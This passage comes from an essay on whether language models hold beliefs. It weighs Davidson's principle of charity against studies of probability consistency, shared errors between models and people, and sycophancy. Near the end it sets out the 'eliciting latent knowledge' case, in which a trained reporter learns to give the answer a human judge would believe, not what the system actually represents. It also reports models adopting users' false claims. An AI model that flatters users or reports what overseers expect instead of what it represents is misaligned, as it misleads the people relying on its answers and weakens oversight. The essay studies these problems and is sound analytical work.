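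Yamin and colleagues studied four medical tasks using DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two settings. For every model in every task, they predicted who was ill with less error when they used the model's decision as well as its stated probability. The error fell by about 15% on average for Llama and by about 5% to 6% for the others, though the averages for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were compatible with no improvement. They also tested whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Decisions clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and clearly did not in only one, Llama on a task about feverish children.

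The models did worse at keeping their probabilities consistent with each other. If half of a group of patients smoke, and the probability of a disease is 20% for smokers and 10% for the rest, then it must be 15% for a patient known only to belong to the group. Yamin and colleagues checked models' probabilities for this kind of consistency and found that their errors were typically substantially larger than those of a statistical baseline. Models that were good at matching decisions to stated probabilities were not reliably good at keeping those probabilities consistent.

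Smolin and Wilder cite other work with similar results. Pal and colleagues (2025) found that models' stated confidence does not match their actions, while Zhu and Griffiths (2024) and Chen and colleagues (2026) found probability judgements that break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder reply that people do all of these things too. This seems right, since nobody concludes from a muddled answer about probabilities that a person has no beliefs. But these findings do count against treating a model's exact figure as its exact degree of belief. If a model gives one patient a 30% risk and another 10%, that is good evidence that it rates the first patient's risk higher, but weaker evidence of anything more precise.

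Passing these tests would also prove less than failing them. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to failing to falsify a report of belief than to proving that the model holds the belief. A sophisticated enough system could misreport its beliefs and choose its actions to match, like Byrne's man with the cup.

### The model, the conversation or the persona

If there are beliefs, something has to hold them. One candidate is the model itself, the fixed weights that serve all its users at once. Another is a single conversation, which combines the weights with the text so far. A third is a persona, a character such as a helpful assistant that the model may take on in many conversations. When the woman types that her key is in the box, it would be odd to say that the weights now believe this, because the same weights are being used in thousands of other conversations that don't mention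 her key. But the model would give the same answer about the capital of France in nearly all of those conversations.

Smolin and Wilder tested how much the preceding conversation affects a model's answer. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about a case without requiring a numerical answer, and collected five different pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain. They then asked for a probability in five separate continuations of each piece, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. About half of the variation among answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. Two copies of a model could therefore read the same patient profile and give different estimates because they had happened to reason differently.

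The weights still affected the answers. In a further test, Smolin and Wilder used answers that followed one piece of reasoning to predict answers that followed another. The predictions were better than chance, though generally worse than predictions based on answers that followed the same reasoning. Both models were much weaker than the strongest available, so the proportions may differ for the strongest models.

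This fits with Chalmers's view that the quasi-agents people talk to are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar answer to the instability objection, that each session produces a separate agent, so an agent playing chess on Tuesday has no interest in the poem another wrote on Monday. They also consider the opposite answer, that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies all the sessions, and that the model's statements differ because they do not always match what it believes. If so, its statements would be much poorer evidence of its beliefs. The reasoning experiment did not compare personas. To do that, researchers would have to give the same case to a model under several assigned characters and check whether its estimates varied by character and stayed consistent for each character across conversations.

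The choice of what to count as the believer affects what "mostly true" could mean. If a user has typed fifty false statements into a conversation, it may contain many false beliefs that the weights would not produce on their own. An interpreter who counts beliefs has to decide whether these belong to the same believer as the rest.

### A model that is consistently wrong

Smolin and Wilder infer z from the model's answers alone, and their equation doesn't include the patient's actual condition. A model could get kidney disease backwards, treating old age, diabetes and high blood pressure as signs of healthy kidneys. It might give a healthy 25-year-old a 60% probability of disease and a sick 70-year-old 5%, and make screening decisions and bets that fit those probabilities. One number per patient would predict this model's answers as well as it would predict the answers of a model that was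 right about the patients.

Smolin and Wilder also ran a stricter test, which checked whether decisions carried information about the real outcome beyond what z contained. They found that strong models' decisions carried little. The backwards model would pass this test too, because everything it does follows from its mistaken estimate. Yamin and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can sincerely hold inaccurate beliefs. Their tests measure whether a model's statements and decisions agree, which they can do even when the model is wrong.

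A charitable interpreter might instead suggest that "chronic kidney disease" means healthy kidneys in the backwards model's reports, since the model gives high probabilities to people with healthy kidneys. "Box" might have meant drawer in the same way in the case of the missing key. The model's beliefs would then be largely true, but it would use words strangely. Other conversations could count against this suggestion, for example if the model defined the disease correctly, but its 16 answers about each patient fit both interpretations.

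## Does charitable interpretation guarantee that most beliefs are true?

A model could believe the opposite of the truth about kidney disease and still give consistent reports about it. Davidson could accept this, because he thought that a speaker can be wrong about any particular subject, though not about nearly everything. If an interpreter concluded that a speaker was just as wrong about keys, boxes, cats and the weather, Davidson would say that the interpreter had misunderstood the speaker's words or that the speaker had no beliefs.

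### Davidson's argument against massive error

Davidson first published the argument in 1977, in "The Method of Truth in Metaphysics", where he wanted to draw conclusions about the world from the way people talk about it. He returned to it in 1983, in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge", to answer sceptics who point out that a person's beliefs might fit together perfectly and still be false. Their standard example is a brain kept in a vat while a computer gives it exactly the experiences of an ordinary life. The brain seems to believe that it has hands and that the sun is out, and it seems to be wrong about both.

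The argument has five steps:

1. An interpreter could, in principle, correctly interpret anyone who has beliefs.
2. To interpret someone correctly, she has to agree with most of the beliefs she attributes to him.
3. So every believer agrees about most things with some possible interpreter.
4. What the two of them agree about is mostly true.
5. So every believer has mostly true beliefs, and massive error is impossible.

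Step 4 moves from agreement to truth. The earlier steps only compare one person's beliefs with another's, and two people can agree about something false.

One of Davidson's two arguments for step 2 concerns causes. Reynolds (1993), in *Skeptical hypotheses and 'omniscient' interpreters*, points out that an interpreter could not identify running rabbits as the cause of a man's sentence unless she also believed that rabbits were running by. She therefore has to begin with beliefs she shares with the man.

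The other concerns what makes a belief about one thing rather than another. Davidson held that nobody can believe that a cloud is passing before the sun without having many other beliefs about clouds and the sun. Reynolds tests this on someone who has no idea what either is made of. He may have many superstitions, but he still believes that clouds bring rain and shade, that the sun gives light and heat, and that he can't hit either with a stone. To make him massively wrong, we would have to suppose he thinks that clouds never appear in the sky, and then it would be hard to say why his beliefs were about clouds.

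Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, finds step 2 implausible anyway. He thinks it is intelligible that a creature could have such bad luck in perception, and such a weak intellect, that most of its beliefs about simple matters are false. He allows that an interpreter who finds too much unreason in a speaker may lose track of what the speaker is being unreasonable about. But this is a reason to find the speaker reasonable, which does not require finding the speaker's beliefs true.

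The cloud example doesn't fully answer Bennett. It shows that a person needs some true general beliefs about clouds, but he could have those and still be wrong nearly every time he thought a cloud was overhead. Davidson needs the claim about causes to rule this out.

### Two brains that agree

The best-known objection to the argument is to step 4. Thorpe (2017), in *Radical interpretation, scepticism, and the possibility of shared error*, quotes a version by the philosopher Barry Stroud. Stroud grants that a successful interpreter will share most of the beliefs she attributes to a speaker, but says it is "a further step" to conclude that those shared beliefs are true.

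Thorpe illustrates the objection with two brains in vats, wired together so that they have the same hallucination. One brain believes that it has hands and that the weather is sunny, and it interprets the other as believing the same about itself and the weather. The two could understand each other easily, but most of what they agreed about would be false.

Ludwig also made this objection in 1992 and added a version aimed at Davidson's existing answer. Davidson had accepted that two people can sometimes understand each other because they share a mistake, but insisted that this can't be the normal case. He explained why by imagining an interpreter who never makes mistakes.

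### An interpreter who knows everything

Davidson asks us to imagine an omniscient interpreter. She has only true beliefs about the world, and she knows what causes, or would cause, a speaker to accept each of his sentences. She interprets him the way anyone else would, so she has to agree with most of what he believes. Since all her beliefs are true, most of his must be true too, which fills the gap at step 4.

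Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in 1985 that Davidson's omniscient interpreter is merely possible. Davidson seems entitled to say only that if she existed, she would think most of a person's beliefs are true. But a world with such an interpreter might be very different from ours, and the same person could be mostly right in that world and mostly wrong in this one. *Possibly v. actually the case* (2003) considers a related charge, that the argument shows only that most beliefs are possibly true, which a sceptic can accept.

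Reynolds answers Foley and Fumerton by specifying how much the two worlds may differ. He pairs any world in which Jones has beliefs with a second world that contains the interpreter. The two worlds match in every respect that doesn't involve minds or meanings, except for whatever the interpreter needs in order to exist. Jones therefore has the same body, history and surroundings in both. In the second world, the interpreter works out what Jones believes and has to agree with most of it, so most of it is true. Philosophers commonly accept that non-mental facts like these settle what a person believes. If so, Jones has practically the same beliefs in the first world, and they are mostly true there too.

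This is a good answer. If a perfect thermometer would show that a bath is at 40 degrees, and putting the thermometer in wouldn't change the water's temperature, then the bath is already at 40 degrees. But Reynolds's version still relies on the claim that an interpreter must agree with the person she interprets.

Bruce Vermazen argued in 1983 that Davidson could not consistently allow an omniscient interpreter. Davidson thought two different translations of a speaker could fit all the possible evidence equally well, and that in that case there is no fact about which of the corresponding beliefs the speaker has. But an omniscient interpreter believes every truth about the non-mental world, so the state of the world seems to determine exactly what she believes.

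Reynolds replies that Vermazen has confused two kinds of determination. If a woman believes all of last week's football results, then the results determine what she believes about last week's football. It doesn't follow that the evidence of her speech and behaviour would determine how to translate her words. Reynolds adds that Davidson's argument could be sound even if one of its premises conflicted with something else Davidson believed.

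It is also unclear why an omniscient interpreter would need charity. Pritchard (2013), in *Davidson and Radical Skepticism*, notes that ordinary interpreters rely on charity largely because they don't know what is causing a stranger's utterances, whereas an omniscient interpreter does know. Silcox (2007), in *On the Conceivability of an Omniscient Interpreter*, defends Davidson's argument but agrees that it looks implausible, because the interpreter is supposed to be omniscient yet use the same methods as a fallible human. Silcox responds by treating the word "belief" as ambiguous.

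Ludwig's objection is more serious. He imagines an interpreter who is wrong about nearly everything, whom Thorpe calls "omni-ignorant". If she can interpret any speaker and interpretation requires agreement, then every speaker must agree with her about most things, and so everyone has mostly false beliefs. Davidson's argument has the same form, so he needs a reason to allow the omniscient interpreter and exclude the omni-ignorant one. Ludwig points out that any such reason would already have to show that we can't be massively mistaken, and then Davidson wouldn't need the omniscient interpreter.

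Bennett uses the omniscient interpreter against Davidson in another way. An omniscient interpreter could presumably understand someone whose beliefs were mostly false, and if so, interpreters don't have to agree with the people they interpret. Ward (1989), in *Skepticism and Davidson's Omniscient Interpreter Argument*, replies that Bennett simply assumes that someone could have mostly false beliefs. This is fair, but Davidson has the same problem, because his omniscient interpreter finds speakers mostly right only if we accept Davidson's assumption that interpretation requires agreement.

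Ward tries to rescue the argument by having us interpret a speaker who has only true beliefs. He argues that if a sceptic grants that there could be such a speaker, the sceptic must be able, in principle, to interpret her. The sceptic must therefore share most of her beliefs, so most of the sceptic's own beliefs must be true. But the sceptic could equally grant that there might be a speaker of the same language with only false beliefs. Ward's reasoning would then show that the sceptic's own beliefs were mostly false, so Ward's version doesn't escape Ludwig's objection.

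In 1999 Davidson said that he regretted introducing the omniscient interpreter. Pritchard quotes him admitting that the appeal to her "does not advance my case". Davidson still accepted the conclusion, but thought he could argue for it better without her.

Pritchard thinks the better argument rests on the view that the simplest beliefs are about whatever usually causes them, which Davidson later supported with triangulation. If that view is right, nobody can be systematically wrong in these beliefs. A. C. Genova objected that this shows only that we have to think of our beliefs as mostly true, not that they are. Pritchard replies that Davidson's later aim was more modest. People who accept his account of belief have no reason to worry about massive error, but someone already convinced by scepticism need not accept the account.

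### Does an interpreter have to be right?

Thorpe thinks that Davidson never needed the omniscient interpreter, because the shared-error objection depends on misreading him as an agreement interpretivist. On agreement interpretivism, a correct interpreter only has to attribute beliefs that match her own. Thorpe argues that Davidson was a truth interpretivist, which means he required a correct interpreter to attribute beliefs that are mostly true. A massively mistaken interpreter could meet the first requirement but not the second.

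His evidence comes from Davidson's account of how to test an interpretation. An interpretation has to help explain what the speaker does as the action of a rational being, and people act on things around them. To explain why a man flipped a light switch, we need to mention the switch, and perhaps say that he wanted the light on and believed that flipping the switch would turn it on. Explaining only why his hand moved upwards would leave his action unexplained.

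Thorpe applies the same reasoning to the sentence "lá se vai um gato". The interpreter in Recife has to explain why passing cats usually cause the man to accept it. To do this, she must believe that cats do cause it, and her explanation fails if they don't. If she has the cause right, then by her theorem about the sentence, the man's belief is true on most of the occasions when he has it, because a cat is there.

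Suppose the interpreter is hallucinating and thinks that parrots prompt the sentence. She may give a neat account of a man who talks about parrots, but it won't explain what this man is doing. Thorpe compares her to someone who has false beliefs about yesterday and tries to explain yesterday's events. Likewise, neither of the two brains has correctly interpreted the other, because each is wrong about what makes the other accept its sentences. Thorpe concludes that a brain in a vat would either have mostly true beliefs about its actual surroundings or have no beliefs, not that nobody could be such a brain.

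Davidson did sometimes write as if agreement were enough, as when he said that interpreters look for a speaker who believes truths "by our own lights". Thorpe replies that anyone explaining yesterday's events has to rely on what she thinks happened, but her explanation succeeds only if it did happen. He likewise takes Davidson's point about the omniscient interpreter to be that she is right about what causes people to accept their sentences, and that any correct interpreter has to be right about this too.

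Thorpe also argues that agreement interpretivism leads to a contradiction. Suppose a woman has hands. The omniscient interpreter believes this and concludes that the woman believes it too. The omni-ignorant interpreter does not believe it and concludes that the woman doesn't either. If correct interpretation requires only matching beliefs, both have interpreted her correctly. An interpretationist must then accept both conclusions as true, which means the woman both does and does not believe that she has hands.

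The example is slightly too simple, because an interpreter has to agree with the woman only about most things and could make an exception for her beliefs about her hands. But neither interpreter can make exceptions everywhere, so one will attribute mostly true beliefs to her and the other mostly false ones.

An agreement interpretivist could avoid the contradiction by saying that people have beliefs only relative to an interpreter, just as a chair is on the left only relative to where someone is standing. But then the woman's beliefs would no longer be guaranteed to be mostly true, because whether they were would depend on who was interpreting her.

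### What Thorpe's reply leaves open

An interpreter can be right about what causes a speaker to accept a sentence and still attribute a false belief to him. In an example from Reynolds, a wax apple is on a table, and Sam behaves as he usually does around apples. An interpreter who knows it is wax will conclude that Sam falsely believes there is an apple on the table. Thorpe can allow for this, since real apples usually cause Sam's apple beliefs. But if Sam had only ever seen wax apples, then under Thorpe's rule his word "apple" would mean the wax objects, and his beliefs would be true. Another interpreter might say that Sam thinks these objects are fruit and is wrong every time. Both interpreters would be right about the causes, so knowing the causes isn't enough to show which interpretation is correct.

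Thorpe's argument therefore also needs the principle that a simple sentence is true in the conditions that usually cause the speaker to accept it. He defends this principle by asking what else the interpreter could use. Many incompatible sets of beliefs would make the speaker coherent, so she can't choose among them by coherence alone. Thorpe argues that she also can't choose the set that fits how things seem to the speaker, because she can't observe how things seem to the speaker before she understands what the speaker says.

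Other interpretationists use different principles. Siantonas (2023) argues that a correct interpretation makes a person as well disposed as possible to gain knowledge, which does not always mean making their beliefs true. On this view, a brain in a vat has many false beliefs about an external world, because it forms them in ways that would ordinarily produce knowledge. An interpreter who followed Siantonas could know everything about the vat and the computer and still conclude that the brain was badly wrong. She would also avoid Thorpe's contradiction, because her conclusions would depend on the facts about the brain and not on her own mistakes.

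So Thorpe has a good answer to the shared-error objection if truth interpretivism is correct. But the contradiction he derives rules out only agreement interpretivism, and he leaves open whether truth interpretivism is correct.

Even if it is, it does little to help someone decide whether to trust a language model. Suppose a woman interprets a model charitably and finds it agrees with her about almost everything. She can conclude that its beliefs are mostly true only if her interpretation is correct. That requires her to be right about what usually causes the model's reports, and if she is badly wrong, her error disqualifies her as an interpreter. She wouldn't notice this from the conversation, any more than either of the brains would. She also can't assume that her mistakes and the model's are unrelated, since people and models can make the same mistakes.

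She therefore needs independent reasons to think her interpretation is correct. She could look in the box, change what she tells the model and see whether its report changes, or check the report against records that neither she nor the model produced. But by the time she has looked in enough boxes to trust her interpretation, she has direct evidence of how often the model is right about keys, and Davidson's argument can't replace that evidence.

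### Attributing beliefs without charity

Colin McGinn rejects the principle of charity itself. In a 1977 paper that Ward quotes, he accepts that what a belief is about depends on its connections with other beliefs, but he denies that any of those beliefs have to be true. For example, an eighteenth-century chemist might think that burning wood releases a substance called phlogiston. To understand him, we have to know that he also thinks metals contain phlogiston and that ash is what remains after the phlogiston has gone. We can tell what he thinks even though all of these beliefs are false.

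Davidson could reply that the chemist has plenty of true beliefs about wood, fire and ash, and that we rely on these to understand the false ones. This is plausible for phlogiston, but it doesn't show that every network of beliefs needs a basis of true ones. Ward, who otherwise sides with Davidson, concedes that without the omniscient interpreter, a set of beliefs could be mostly false and still give each belief in it its content.

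McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, also argues that charity would prove too much. If interpretation had to be charitable, nobody could even raise the traditional worries about whether there is an external world or other people have minds, which McGinn considers absurd. But Davidson wanted to show that massive error is impossible, so he would count the consequence about the external world as a success. The argument will persuade only people who are already confident that massive error is possible.

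McGinn's own method of interpretation is a more serious challenge. The interpreter first works out what perceptual experiences a person has, and then attributes beliefs and meanings. If a man has an experience as of a cat in front of him, she can attribute to him the belief that a cat is there, whether or not there is one, so she never has to assume that he is mostly right.

Thorpe would object that the interpreter can't find out about the man's experiences so early. Reynolds reports that McGinn later proposed another kind of evidence, the man's behaviour. For example, someone who moves in a square path probably believes that he is going around something square. The interpreter can also consider what such behaviour evolved to do.

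Reynolds tests this with a thought experiment. Aliens raise exact copies of human beings and suspend each one in empty space, thousands of miles from any ordinary object. Machines give each copy's body the same stimulation that its twin on Earth receives. One woman moves as if she were eating or driving, but she has no food or car. Her experiences and her movements both suggest that she is wrong about almost everything around her.

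Reynolds thinks she isn't. She has spent her life learning to respond to the machines and does it well. If she doesn't "eat", she goes hungry, and if she doesn't step out of the way of a "car", the machines injure her. Reynolds admits that this isn't conclusive, since useful beliefs can be false. He then imagines being warned that he will spend five minutes in the void. He would seem to feel rain on a city street, and might move as if he did, but he wouldn't believe that it was raining. He concludes that experiences and movements don't settle what a person believes.

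McGinn could answer that they do settle it for someone who has no reason to distrust them. Reynolds therefore supposes that somebody tells the woman the truth. She would still have to talk about rain and cars much as before, to communicate with the others and to avoid injury. Reynolds compares her to the philosopher George Berkeley, who believed that God, not matter, caused people's sensations, but didn't think ordinary people were wrong about whether they were eating dinner. She could likewise think her companions were wrong about what cars are made of but right that one is coming.

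This keeps their beliefs true, but it makes "car" refer to something in the alien machinery. Anyone who thinks they mean real cars will side with McGinn. Michael Williams made a similar complaint about the omniscient interpreter, in a passage Pritchard quotes. The interpreter would take the words of a brain in a vat to be about events in the computer, but the brain would not understand itself that way.

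In one respect, McGinn's method is easier to apply to a chatbot than to a person, because an interpreter can read all the text the chatbot has received in the conversation, whether or not it experiences anything. If she reads there that the key is in the box, she can attribute that belief to the chatbot without first deciding whether the text is accurate. If this is a legitimate way to interpret a model, a successful interpretation would not show that the model's beliefs were mostly true.

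### How much "most" covers

Even if Davidson is right that every believer has mostly true beliefs, it is hard to say what "mostly" means, because nobody has a good way of counting beliefs. Jackman considers a person who would agree, if asked, that her bed will not turn to oatmeal while she sleeps. Many people would hesitate to say that she already believes this. If she does, she also believes that it won't turn to custard, that it won't turn to sand, and so on without end. Nearly all of her beliefs would then be true even if she were wrong about her health, her marriage and her bank balance.

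Ward argues that Davidson can't have meant "most" as a simple proportion, because a person could have infinitely many true beliefs and infinitely many false ones. He follows Vermazen, who took Davidson to want the best kind of agreement rather than the largest amount, with beliefs near the centre of a person's network of beliefs mattering most. Reynolds settles for broad agreement on many of the important topics, and admits that this is vague.

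Davidson's case is strongest for simple beliefs about one's surroundings, because present objects and events regularly cause them. Nothing in view so directly prompts a belief about what caused a war or whether a new drug will turn out to be safe. Reynolds thinks that most human beliefs probably come from perception, since a person gains dozens of them just by looking around. But he adds that this may be true only of people. Some other creature might perceive less than we do and form false mathematical beliefs very quickly. A chatbot that only receives text likewise gains few beliefs, if any, by looking around, so an interpreter can't assume that it has enough accurate perceptual beliefs to outnumber its errors.

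The guarantee also allows for error about any particular matter, however important. Davidson held in *The Method of Truth in Metaphysics* that error can be local but never massive. Pritchard notes that Davidson also accepted that mostly true beliefs might still fall short of knowledge. Suppose a nurse asks a model how much of a drug to give a child. The model may have true beliefs about children, tablets, milligrams and what the drug treats, and still be wrong about the dose. On Davidson's view, the nurse needs to attribute many of those true beliefs to the model even to understand its answer as a mistake about that drug.

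## What if the interpreter and the model make the same mistakes?

Suppose the model gives the nurse a wrong dose that she already believes is right. Its answer matches what she thinks, so she may feel surer than before. Thorpe's two brains in vats have the same problem with each other. He replies that neither has interpreted the other correctly, but this gives the nurse no way to notice her mistake.

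The brains were a thought experiment, but shared mistakes are an ordinary risk with language models. People much like the nurse wrote the text the models were trained on, and people or other models then scored the models' answers.

### Where shared mistakes come from

Shaving doesn't make hair grow back thicker, but many people believe it does, and a model that learns to predict what people write will learn to predict this claim too. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law and finance. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. We would expect this if the false answers came from the training text, since larger models are better at imitating it.

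These scores come from models of the GPT-3 generation and are now out of date. People scored 94% on the same questions, so a typical interpreter would have disagreed with most of the false answers. The models had picked up mistakes that some people make, and an interpreter risked accepting a false answer only where she made the same mistake.

Developers now add a great deal of training on feedback, which corrects many of these mistakes but can reward others. A rater who believes the story about shaving tends to prefer an answer that repeats it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can strengthen some kinds of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. One suggested reason is that raters favour answers that affirm the user's position. Using a second model as the rater avoids one person's quirks, but that model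 probably learned from much of the same text.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a woman and a model each answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, and each gets 90% right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so they agree on 82% of the questions. Of the answers they agree on, 81/82, or 98.8%, are true.

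Now suppose that both are wrong on the same 6% of the questions, and each is wrong alone on a different 4%, so both are right on 86%. They agree on 92% of the questions, and 86/92, or 93.5%, of those answers are true. If they share all their errors, they always agree and 90% of the answers are true, which is no better than the woman would do on her own.

| Questions both get wrong | Questions they agree on | Agreed answers that are true |
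|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 82% | 98.8% |
| 6% | 92% | 93.5% |
| 10% (all errors shared) | 100% | 90% |

The more errors they share, the more often they agree and the less likely an agreed answer is to be true. If each is right 90% of the time and e is the proportion of questions that both get wrong, they agree on 0.8 + 2e of the questions, and the proportion of agreed answers that are true is (0.8 + e) / (0.8 + 2e). If the woman knew that each was right 90% of the time, she could work out e from the rate of agreement.

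But she can't learn that from the agreement itself. If two people make independent errors and are each right on 95.8% of questions, they agree on 92% of them, and 99.8% of their agreed answers are true. They would also agree on 92% if each were right on only 4.2%, but almost all of their agreed answers would then be false, as in the philosophical objection about shared error.

### How often models make the same mistake

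Researchers have mostly measured shared errors between models, because models are easier to test in large numbers than people. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the other collection, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

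Even people answering independently would share more wrong answers than random picking predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Shared mistakes are still just as much of a problem for someone who relies on agreement. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

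The closest real counterpart to the yes-or-no arithmetic is in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs for which the right choice was known. They averaged 92% accuracy, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means that errors are independent and 1 means that they always coincide. The errors in the middle row of the table have almost exactly the same correlation, so any two of these models would be in roughly the position of the woman and the model who are wrong together on 6% of questions.

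Better models also seem to share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for models that shared a company or architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Five small open models that Hossain and colleagues tested as judges were right only 66% of the time on the same 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.20.

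Nobody has settled why models make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which found that models erred in the same direction when they estimated quantities, lists several possible causes, including similar training text and mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, models that seem to share an error may all be right. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) warns that errors can also cluster just because some questions are harder than others. Difficulty is probably not the main explanation, though. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for it, using the small models' errors to measure how hard each pair was, the correlation among the stronger models hardly changed on that set of questions.

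Kim and colleagues also graded models against the answers of another model, the judge, instead of the real answer key. The judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it shared with them, and it underrated more accurate models because it rejected their correct answers where its own were wrong. An interpreter who checks a model's beliefs against her own will make both mistakes, so she will underrate a model that is more accurate than she is.

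### How much people share with models

Models can share errors that people don't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for equally accurate judges whose errors were independent. Kohli counted an answer as right if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, so a typical person would have disagreed with the models every time they were all wrong.

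*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of 416 people with those of AI models on 3,957 items, which included checking facts, spotting unsafe actions by AI agents and detecting deception. The majority answer of three people was right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of the items, more than the 13% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

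Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that models found hard, so these error rates are higher than they would be for everyday questions. The comparison between the two correlations is more useful, and suggests that a person is a better check on a model than a second model is, but not an independent one.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also found that people and models tend to err in the same direction when they make forecasts. It tested prompts that told a model to disagree or to correct for human mistakes, but only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation between human and model errors negative. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday problem could raise or lower the accuracy of both people and models.

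A person also becomes worse at checking a model's answers once she has seen its suggestions. In one part of the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet offered people three possible answers with reasons. On the items that Sonnet got wrong by itself, people were right 36.7% of the time without this help and only 20.6% of the time with it, although they did better with help on the items that Sonnet got right. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the drop. Still, we would expect a similar drop in someone who has spent a year learning about medicine from a chatbot and then uses that knowledge to judge the chatbot's answers.

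### When a model adopts the user's mistake

Users can also influence models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took multiple-choice questions that four recent models had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. When the claim came from the user, the models often switched to the wrong answer. They switched even more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool.

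If a model were merely trying to please the user, it should matter whether the user will see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models in one condition that only a private grader would see it, and this made little difference. They conclude that the models treat the user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. Training this habit away may also make a model discount more reliable sources. On a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But Opus 5 also accepted suggestions from more reliable sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

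Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured smaller shifts, such as a model becoming less definite without changing sides. They wrote up to 32 prompts about each of 349 claims, in which the user seemed to believe the claim, doubt it or have no view. They then used other models to estimate how probable each prompt and each answer made the claim sound, and fitted

logit(c) = α + β · logit(v)

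where v is the probability that the user's words suggest and c is the probability that the model's answer suggests. The Pander Score is β multiplied by 100, averaged over the claims. A model that ignores the user's opinion scores 0. With a score of 28, if the user goes from sounding 20% sure to sounding 80% sure, an answer that would otherwise sit at 50% moves from about 40% to about 60%.

In ordinary conversation, the leading models' scores ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Botas and colleagues screened out prompts that gave new evidence, so a careful reasoner should have scored close to 0. When the user set a task that took the claim for granted, the scores rose to between 17 and 70, and even Claude Fable 5 scored 19. An interpreter could easily miss this, because a model that corrects her when she asks a question may go along with the same mistake when she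 asks it to draft a letter.

A model's style can also affect its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound friendlier. When users stated a false belief, the friendlier versions' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Training three of the models to use a cold, direct style instead did not cause the same loss of accuracy.

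A model that adopts the user's view can agree with the user more often without becoming more accurate. In the earlier example with independent errors, the woman and the model disagree on 18% of questions, and each is right on half of these. If she states her answer first and the model switches to it in a quarter of these cases, they agree on 86.5% of questions instead of 82%. The model is still right 90% of the time, because it gains as many true answers as it loses. But only 96.2% of their agreed answers are true, down from 98.8%. She can avoid this by asking before she says what she thinks, though that won't remove errors that she and the model already shared.

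### Two kinds of reporter

Approval could also affect what a model learns to report. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, works out what a camera in the vault will show after a given series of actions. To do this well, it has to represent a lot about what is happening in the vault, including things the camera doesn't show. Developers then train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal workings.

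They want what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which puts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. But they might get a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

Both reporters answer yes if the diamond sits on its stand in plain view, and no if a thief walks out with it in front of the camera. Their answers differ if the thief first puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The direct translator answers no, because the predictor represents the theft. The human simulator answers yes, because someone watching the video would think the diamond was safe.

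Training can't easily separate the direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents, from the human simulator, which reports what a human judge would believe. The developers need correct answers to train on, so they use cases in which the judge is confident and right. If the predictor is also right in those cases, both reporters give the same answer and get the same score. If the judge gets a case wrong, training rewards the human simulator for repeating her mistake and penalises the direct translator for answering correctly. A few such errors therefore do more harm than random ones would, because they all favour the human simulator.

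An interpreter who relies on agreement is in the same position as the judge. A human simulator would agree with her about everything she had a view on, so the principle of charity would give her no reason to suspect it. The experiments on sycophancy suggest that current models don't simply simulate the user, since they often agree with a reliable source when the user doesn't, but they could still have learned to say what a typical rater would accept.

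### Attempts to get the right reporter

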